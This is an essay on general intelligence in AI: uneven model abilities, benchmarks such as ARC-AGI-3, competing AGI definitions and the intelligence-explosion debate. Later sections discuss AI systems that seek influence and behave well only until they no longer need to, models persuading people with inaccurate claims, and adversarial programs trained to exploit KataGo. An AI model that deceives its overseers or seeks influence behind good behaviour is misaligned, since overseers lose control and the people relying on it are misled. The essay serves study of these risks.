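A general-purpose model could also play superb chess by running Stockfish, but so could anyone with a phone. If we allow tools for one side, we have to allow them for both, and then people no longer lose at chess or Go. They also do much better at mathematics, since a mathematician can use Astra. It then matters more whether the person adds anything to the machine's performance than which of them would win alone.

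Cost also complicates the comparison. In 72 hours, a brain uses about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, which is less than a dollar's worth of electricity in most countries, whereas Epoch allowed each model $300 for the same period. But the $300 also pays for chips and OpenAI's profits, and hiring a mathematician costs far more than powering a brain. The $44,000 that Epoch spent per solved problem would pay for several months of a mathematician's time, which seems cheap for a problem that has been open for decades. On Goertzel's efficient measure, the ranking therefore depends on whether we count energy or money, and on how we allocate the high costs of training a model and educating a mathematician.

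The models also relied on people to pose the problems and to write most of what they learned from. Epoch gave them a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. We can therefore infer little from their success about what they could have discovered without human culture, though this is no reason to deny them credit for a proof, since human mathematicians depend on their predecessors too. AlphaZero relied less on human knowledge because it learned chess from the rules alone, but it could do so only because people had given it a game simple enough to simulate perfectly.

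To dominate humans, a single model would have to keep all these strengths and also match people at everything else, including tasks most people find easy.

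## The uneven abilities of current AI systems

Goertzel's claim about bias implies that any AI model will be much better at some tasks than others, however many it can do. In 2023, he called language models "closed-scope" systems, which can do some of the tasks that people illustrate on the Internet. That scope is broader than any one person's, so the models can look general, but he thought they couldn't apply what they had learned to very different contexts. If he was right, models should do well at tasks that are common in their training and badly at equally simple ones that are rare.

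### Common answers and rare ones

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this training to affect a model's answers even on tasks with a single right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that take much the same steps but differ in how often they appear online. In one pair, the model had to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

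| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Similar task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of one letter | 82% | Decode a shift of two letters | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
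| Sort numbers from low to high | 82% | Sort numbers from high to low | 80% |

The last row is a useful check. In a large collection of web pages, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. The two ways of sorting numbers appear about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

GPT-4 also did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text. With a shift of 13 letters, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an answer is proportional to

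(how well the answer fits the coded message) × (how likely the answer is as a piece of text)

A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second term, the answer's likelihood in ordinary text, wouldn't matter. But suppose a model is slightly unsure of one letter and gives "their names were chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "their names were changed" a fit of 0.1. If the "changed" version is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives it a score of 2, against 0.9 for the correct answer. GPT-4 made this mistake. When its decoding failed completely, it sometimes answered with a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

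People are also better at familiar versions of a task. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. But someone who can decode a shift of one letter can surely decode a shift of two, so GPT-4 evidently hadn't learned the general method. Some other models came closer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, although it still did especially well at 13, the most common one. They didn't prompt the models to work step by step, and they claimed only that rare tasks are harder for these models, not impossible.

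OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems before answering, which made it an early test of whether better training would remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better on rare tasks. It joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's.

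o1 also produced far more text while working out the second-letter task than the first-letter one, even though it almost never got either wrong. An agent that needs more work to do the rare task is still biased towards the common one, because that task is cheaper for it. And when the researchers made sorting harder, by using only words that began with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

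### A Go program that loses to amateurs

AI systems can have uneven skills even without training on human text. KataGo, the program that scored professionals' moves in Shin and colleagues' study, learned Go by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to exploit it. The second program, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

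The most effective trick is to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then surround KataGo's ring. KataGo seems to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer.

KataGo beats professionals, the second program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the second program. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because amateurs would have to be rated above professionals. If each opponent counts as a separate environment, KataGo doesn't dominate amateurs, because it does worse than they do against the second program, even though it does vastly better against nearly everyone else.

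The weakness was hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: adding examples of the trick to KataGo's training, as its developers had done; training attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds; and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat these defences in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same trick.

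This comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human professional. Anyone who could might find some strange ways to win. But a professional who lost several games to the same trick would work it out and stop falling for it. KataGo can't do that because it doesn't learn between games unless someone retrains it.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

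Programming offers newer evidence, since the same problem can be set in a common language or a very rare one. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 problems in languages that programmers invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. The best models solved every problem in Python, but in these languages they solved only the easiest problems, and no more than 11.2% in any one language. Showing them three worked examples hardly helped.

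In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave models a workspace for the same problems. The models could save files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. The first results column below shows GPT-5.4's best score from the earlier study, and the others show scores with a workspace.

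| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, earlier study | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15% | 5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 went from almost complete failure to almost complete success because of the software around it. Much of the improvement came from avoiding the unfamiliar languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program that generated the program they needed, without being told to. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

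People do something similar when they use algebra to answer questions about four-dimensional space. The underlying bias remains, but it no longer prevents success. This counts against Goertzel's view that language models can't get far beyond familiar material, at least for the strongest models of 2026.

The weaker models needed more than a description of the strategy. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of the Brainfuck problems when Sharma and colleagues gave it written advice. It solved 64 when they gave it Python code for building Brainfuck programs, but no solutions. With the same code, Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, improved only from four problems to seven.

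A language's rarity doesn't fully explain these scores. Whitespace is much rarer than Brainfuck, but the models did best in Whitespace once they had a workspace. Brainfuck is also very awkward, because programmers have to track every position in memory by hand. People would presumably find it awkward too, but neither study tested them.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small puzzle games that allow a more direct comparison between AI systems and people. Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the games follow his plan of testing how efficiently someone learns something new. Each game has several levels and takes place on a grid of coloured cells. Players have to work out the rules and the aim without any words, numbers or familiar symbols.

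The foundation scores each level a model completes by dividing the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model used, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human therefore scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a typical human.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible for the test if at least two of them finished every level. An ordinary person would score less than 100%, because some people don't finish and many who do use more moves than the player who sets the standard.

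The foundation's paper gives the first score below, and its announcements *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the rest.

| Month in 2026 | Best model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with the foundation's standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

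If Astra completed every level with the standard software, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more moves than the good human player. In March, the best models could barely get past the first levels.

The choice between 62.7% and 99.9% depends on whether OpenAI's features, which manage what information from earlier in the game stays available to Astra, count as part of the model. The lower figure is better for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same software. But people use their own memories in the test, so if OpenAI's features would help with any long task, it seems fair to include them when comparing Astra with people.

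The foundation hired researchers to write software to help AI models play a few of its public games, then tested the software on other games. One version raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game. This shows that Opus 4.6 could read the first game's grid and choose sensible moves once someone had given it a good approach, though such help may transfer poorly to other games.

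### Whether training removes the gaps

The rise from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months could be because models became much better at learning new games, or because companies trained them on thousands of similar games, which would make the private ones less new to the models. The foundation believes similar training happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour code (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt didn't mention colours.

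The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games unlike the 25 public ones. It also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest they were too similar. But all the games share a format, and a company could generate others like them. The scores alone can't show how much of the progress would carry over to a test that looked completely different.

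The foundation argues in its paper that reasoning models can automate work in any field where they already have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, so that training can reward the right ones. Programming and mathematics meet these conditions well, which would explain the fast progress there. Persuasion is a poor fit because no exact test can show which argument will change someone's mind. Yet ordinary chatbots out-argued champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so exact feedback can't be the only way for models to become highly skilled.

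The Go results are consistent with this rapid progress because ARC-AGI-3 gives an average over a fixed set of games, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a program to search for KataGo's worst failure. A program trained to invent games that Astra would lose would very likely succeed, even though Astra scored 99.9% on the existing ones. Legg proved that every predictor has some sequence it can't learn, and further training only changes which sequence that is.

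A model's bias against a particular task often doesn't last long once a company has a reason to remove it, but the bias towards tasks that companies measure and pay for is more persistent. Data and automatic checks are expensive, and the foundation expects companies to automate work first where they can do so profitably. A task that nobody tests could stay difficult for models for years without showing up in any score.

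### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that they don't gain each ability separately. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked at more recent models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The main pattern was that some models were better at nearly everything. The next most important was that some models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, while others had the opposite profile.

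Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and concluded that three factors fitted the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

These correlations are real but have a fairly ordinary explanation. Newer and larger models tend to be trained with more data, more computing power and better methods, all of which raise many scores at once. Similarly, shoe size is strongly correlated with vocabulary among children of different ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Many of the models in Ilić's analysis were also modified copies of a few originals, so they weren't independent examples.

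Models with similar scores on one test can also differ greatly on another, even when scores on the two tests are strongly correlated. Across the six models that Sharma and colleagues tested with a workspace, average scores in the strange languages have a correlation of about 0.7 with scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but this correlation is about as strong as many between human mental tests. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored less than three points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and 76 points below it in the strange languages.

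Like the *g* factor in people, the common factor doesn't measure how wide a range of tasks any one model can handle.

### Measuring breadth separately from level

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that applies to a single agent. They plot the agent's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the agent is more general the more sharply the curve falls. An agent is fully general, in their sense, if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it.

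Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first agent fails only on hard tasks, so its generality is as high as possible. The second fails at many easy tasks and succeeds at many hard ones, so it must be specialised in some way. Its generality is only 0.2 on this measure, which is one divided by the spread of its curve.

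Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. They found that some very specialised agents were highly capable, while some general ones were not. They also rarely found diminishing returns in generality among highly capable groups. This is some evidence that agents need not become narrower as they become more capable, although the AI systems in the study were much older than today's language models.

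The results depend heavily on how we measure difficulty. Sharma and Chopra rated their programming problems by the method needed to solve them, regardless of the language. Suppose a model solves every problem in Python but, in Befunge-98, only 45% of the easy ones and none of the others, which was GPT-5.4's best result in the earlier study. With the two languages combined, it solves 72.5% of the easy problems and 50% of the rest, so it looks specialised. If we instead count every Befunge-98 problem it failed as very difficult, the model looks almost perfectly general.

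The uneven abilities of AI models are a serious problem for comparing them with people. If we rank tasks by how hard they are for people, models look specialised, because they fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some very hard ones. People would look specialised instead if we ranked tasks by how hard they are for models.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect AI systems to have uneven abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Both terms are deliberately relative. A strange intelligence combines strengths and weaknesses that people aren't used to seeing together, but it isn't necessarily worse. For example, an image classifier might recognise thousands of kinds of object and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel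 compare such errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack general intelligence.

One argument against ranking intelligences on a single line is that it loses a lot of information if different abilities are only weakly correlated. For current AI models, this argument is weaker than it looks, because benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Someone choosing between two models could learn quite a lot from one overall score.

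But the single line comes from comparing models with each other, and people can't be placed on it. In March 2026, members of the public could finish games on which the best models scored 0.5%, while the same models could answer mathematics questions from FrontierMath that hardly any of those people would have understood. No position for people on the line would predict both results. The common factor is still compatible with the strange-intelligence account, because one number can reasonably summarise differences among similar systems even though it is a poor way to compare those systems with people.

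Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines are built differently. They think an AI with superhuman strengths and some human-level or worse abilities is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. Their prediction doesn't follow from unevenness alone. Suppose a person scores 6 on each of three tasks and a model scores 2, 9 and 10. If further training adds 5 points to each of the model's scores, they become 7, 14 and 15. The model is then as uneven as before, but it beats the person at all three tasks.

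## What the two claims imply for AGI

Whether a machine with uneven abilities counts as an AGI depends on the definition. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Four months earlier, another group had scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI. The two groups disagree more about how much an AGI must be able to do than about what the models can do.

### Matching human breadth

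In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing AGI into levels. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, they compare a system with people who are skilled at each task. A competent AGI matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence beats everyone. Even in a 2025 update, they put current systems below competent, at a level they call emerging AGI.

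Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not random members of the public. But comparing machines with specialists sets a higher standard than "competent" suggests. Someone who is better than half of all translators is rarely better than half of all accountants, programmers and chemists too, so hardly any human would count as a competent AGI. Whether a person or a model qualifies depends on how wide a "wide range" is. If it is narrow enough for some people to qualify, today's models may qualify too.

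*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares machines with a single person, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
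|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that a model with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. If we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, as *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* does with its three kinds of intelligence, GPT-5 would score zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that researchers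 chose the weights and adapted the tests to judge AI, although psychologists didn't develop the theory for that purpose, and says researchers should disclose those choices.

A more serious objection is that the test measures the parts of a human mind, whereas Goertzel's definition concerns what an agent can achieve. A person blind from birth would lose all the points for vision, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also try to exclude workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of its work. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

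People use workarounds too, such as notebooks, and we give them credit for the results. Workarounds can also help machines a lot. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, and 99.9% with them. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much shorter than a month's work, so Hendrycks and colleagues could still be right about long projects.

### The case that AGI has already arrived

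In their *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) rely on something close to Goertzel's claim about bias. They argue that no person can do everything, so we shouldn't require it of a machine. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they point out that people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but are still generally intelligent.

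Chen and colleagues judge machines by increasingly demanding levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

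In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. He's right that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. But a table that covered every 100-word question with a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 10³⁰⁰ entries, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Goertzel's definition excludes such a table because it requires an agent to work with limited resources.

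Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that companies train models to do well on benchmarks, and that performance drops when conditions change even slightly. They also dismiss solutions to Erdős problems as mostly recombining known techniques, but that view is harder to defend now that a model has disproved the unit-distance conjecture. They cite AI's small effect on the economy as well, which is weak evidence against AGI because a new technology can be very capable long before most firms learn to use it.

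Their point about changed conditions most damages the argument of Chen and colleagues, who start from the common idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If no general intelligence is universal, one failure doesn't disqualify a machine, but that doesn't make any number of failures acceptable or all failures equally important. A month after the article appeared, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while ordinary people could finish its games. The ability to learn something unfamiliar matters more than most other abilities because it affects how well an agent copes with every new task.

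A similar objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both then take up Go, the faster learner will probably be better at it for a long time. The case for calling models AGI was therefore weaker in February than in September, when Astra did far better on the same games.

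*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether the term applies to AI, but to decide whether to trust a machine with a particular job, we need to know which abilities it has.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

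Goldfeder and colleagues think that neither humans nor machines can be truly general, and would rather drop the term AGI. They propose that AI research aim instead for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

An SAI can specialise when necessary, so it doesn't need to have all its skills at once. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win because they don't spend resources on unrelated tasks. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program that DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They conclude that the AI that predicts protein shapes should not also be the one that folds laundry.

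But they accept that one system could match the specialists by sending each task to a different specialised part of itself. That system would still be one AI that does both kinds of folding. A general model can also run AlphaFold, as a chemist does. So the advantage of specialised parts is only a weak reason to expect separate AIs.

The proposal's biggest problem is that SAI is at least as general as most of the definitions it is meant to replace. Learning to beat people at *anything* they can do is a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also include only tasks with "utility", but they don't define it. Before anyone can test for SAI, someone has to decide which tasks are useful, which means choosing weights, as every measure of general intelligence requires.

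Speed of learning is also misleading unless we account for what the learner already knew, as Chollet's measure tries to do. Emphasizing learning is still better than relying on long lists of skills, because nobody can list in advance every task an agent might face.

### Why a machine that equals people would exceed them

Goertzel doesn't expect AI to pass through the stage of rough equality with people that the phrase "human-level AI" suggests, because a machine that matched people at everything else would still be far better at tasks such as arithmetic, as computers already are.

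Hendrycks and colleagues' scale doesn't show this lead, because it gives each ability at most 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing, so being ten times better at them wouldn't have raised its score. To reach 100, a later model would have to become as good as a person at remembering what it learns. It would presumably keep its other advantages, and it could copy its memories to a thousand other machines.

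The improvement could also be sudden. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. Suppose a person scores 1 each for mathematics, writing speed and memory, while a machine scores 5, 20 and 0.01. If a job needs all three abilities together, we might multiply the scores, which gives both the person and the machine a result of 1. If the machine's memory then improves to 1, its result jumps to 100. If the job needs each ability separately and we add the scores, the same improvement raises the machine's total only from 25.01 to 26.

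These figures are invented, and real jobs fall somewhere between the two cases. Running a company for a year depends much more on memory than translating a letter does. But the example shows that a machine's last important weakness could hide how far ahead it is in other ways. People may therefore have little time to get used to machines that are only as capable as humans.

### Growth past human level

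In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion.

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this won't happen, because intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He argued that if a mind is adapted to a particular situation, improving the brain alone can't make the mind more intelligent without limit, because something else will limit it.

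Chollet also argued that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve much more than other talented people, so their circumstances seem to limit them. Science improves itself too, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but Chollet thought its progress had been roughly steady despite an exponential increase in effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues later found a similar pattern in computer chips, where it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling at the same rate.

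Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar case the same year. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do. He expected engineers to produce many kinds of specialised minds, because improving one ability usually means giving up some of another. He also argued that thinking alone can't solve most problems, because they also require experiments, which take time.

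Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that one general ability has already taken humans far beyond the situation they evolved for. *If Anyone Builds It*, the website of a book he co-wrote, gives the example of falcons and whales. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, although their ancestors never had to do either. *General intelligence*, a page on LessWrong, points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

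Yudkowsky is right that a better brain can make a huge difference even in the same surroundings. Chollet could answer that people reached the Moon and the ocean floor with the help of a culture that took thousands of years to develop, but chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't become engineers, so culture can't be the whole explanation. Something about the human brain lets people benefit from culture, and it presumably evolved through fairly modest changes to an ape's brain. The octopus example mainly shows that a brain needs a suitable body, and a computer doesn't need an octopus's body to design chips.

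Their disagreement about science is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky answers that scientists' brains haven't improved, so the history of science shows what happens when more people of the same ability work on harder problems, not what would happen if the researchers themselves kept getting better.

In a simple model of AI self-improvement, each AI designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes 12 months. If every design is equally hard, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of generations will fit into two years. But if each design is three times as hard as the last, the next ones take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. So whether progress speeds up depends on whether AIs get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

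We can't tell from Goertzel's two claims whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If humans aren't the most general intelligence possible, progress doesn't have to stop at the human level, but it could still be slow. If every agent favours some goals over others, no machine will be best at everything, as Kelly says, but a machine doesn't need to be best at everything to improve AI. It only needs to be good at AI research and to have enough chips, electricity and experimental results. An explosion could therefore happen in a fairly narrow set of abilities, or fail to happen in very general ones because the experiments take too long.

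### Intelligence and final goals

More capable machines are useful only if they are aligned, meaning they do what people actually want. Some people hope that intelligence will ensure this, because a very intelligent machine would realise that a foolish or cruel goal isn't worth pursuing.

Nick Bostrom rejects this hope. His 2012 orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing ways to achieve an aim. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand why people dislike its plans and still have no reason to change them.

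A chess engine shows why the thesis is plausible. A programmer can make the engine try to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions. It still searches through possible moves in the same way, but it becomes very good at giving its pieces away. Its skill at looking ahead doesn't determine whether it tries to win or lose.

The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent could want, so it can be true even if every agent is better at achieving some goals than others. A machine that was excellent at engineering and bad at comforting people could still have comforting people as its final goal. It would then either comfort them badly or use its engineering skill to earn money and hire nurses to do it.

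Limited resources rule out a few combinations of intelligence and goal, which is why Bostrom says "almost". For example, a thermostat can't have justice as a goal, because it can't represent justice. But the exceptions mostly involve simple minds with complicated goals, so they don't protect against a powerful mind with a simple goal.

Goertzel accepts that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals may be possible in principle, but he thinks the two depend on each other in practice, a view he calls the interdependency thesis. Particular people will design an AGI, train it on particular data and teach it by working with it, rather than pick it at random from all possible minds. He expects this process to shape both its abilities and its values, so some goals will be much more likely than others at each level of intelligence.

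This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the orthogonality thesis to predict that a superintelligence will probably be dangerous. The thesis is about what is possible, and we need evidence about how people build AIs to judge what is likely. But Goertzel's link between intelligence and goals isn't reassuring by itself. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced want sex, company and sweet food, and many use contraception. An AI's goals may similarly depend on its training without being the goals its trainers intended.

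### Goals that are easy to measure

Training works best when it is easy to check whether a model has succeeded. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could cause a slow disaster even if no machine ever rebels.

He pointed out that people can use trial and error to get better at whatever they can measure. Many things they care about are hard to measure, so they use substitutes. A police force that wants to prevent crime may count reported crimes, and an investor who wants control over resources may track an account balance. With ordinary human effort, improving the substitute often improves the real goal too. A much more powerful system could improve the substitute without advancing the real goal, for example by discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

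Machines could also weaken people's ability to notice what is going wrong. Christiano contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. It is much easier to measure whether someone has changed their mind than whether they understand the subject better. The persuasion experiments of 2026 illustrate his concern, because the AI's inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as its accurate ones.

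People often replace a bad measure when they see it failing. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where they can't easily see the failure, or where the companies and governments that benefit from the measure don't want to change it. In the same essay, he described a faster kind of failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. These systems then behave well only until they no longer need to.

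Later that year, Christiano explained the problem using strategy-stealing, an idea from game theory. In some games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves. Christiano asked whether something similar applies to the future. Suppose people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources, and misaligned AIs control the rest. If people can copy every effective strategy that the misaligned AIs use, they should keep roughly 99% of the influence over what happens.

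Copying won't work if AI helps some goals much more than others. Suppose AI lets a group that only wants to accumulate wealth grow its resources by 30% a year, while a group that cares about a good life for everyone manages 10%. If the first group starts with 1% of the resources and the second with 99%, the first will overtake the second in about 28 years.

The second group could respond by accumulating wealth now and deciding how to use it later, which is why Christiano framed the idea in terms of flexible influence. But the group needs AIs that leave it in real control of the wealth, and real control is harder to measure than an account balance. The group also has to keep its people safe and its values intact in the meantime, concerns the other group may not share. Bias toward goals is therefore relevant to alignment even though it doesn't determine what an agent wants, because machines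 that are much better at helping with some human goals than with others can change which goals prevail.

### Whether AI can do alignment research

The most hopeful possibility is that AI will be good at alignment research too. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an AI agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias in other models with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic raised the question of whether language models could help to align themselves. Anthropic also reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

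The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its scores on three to five safety tests. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

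Each test's score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined the scores using a geometric mean, so that an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only one test. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while closing 90% and 0% gives zero.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also improved results on another test that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, the improvement held up in longer conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

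For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't help. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

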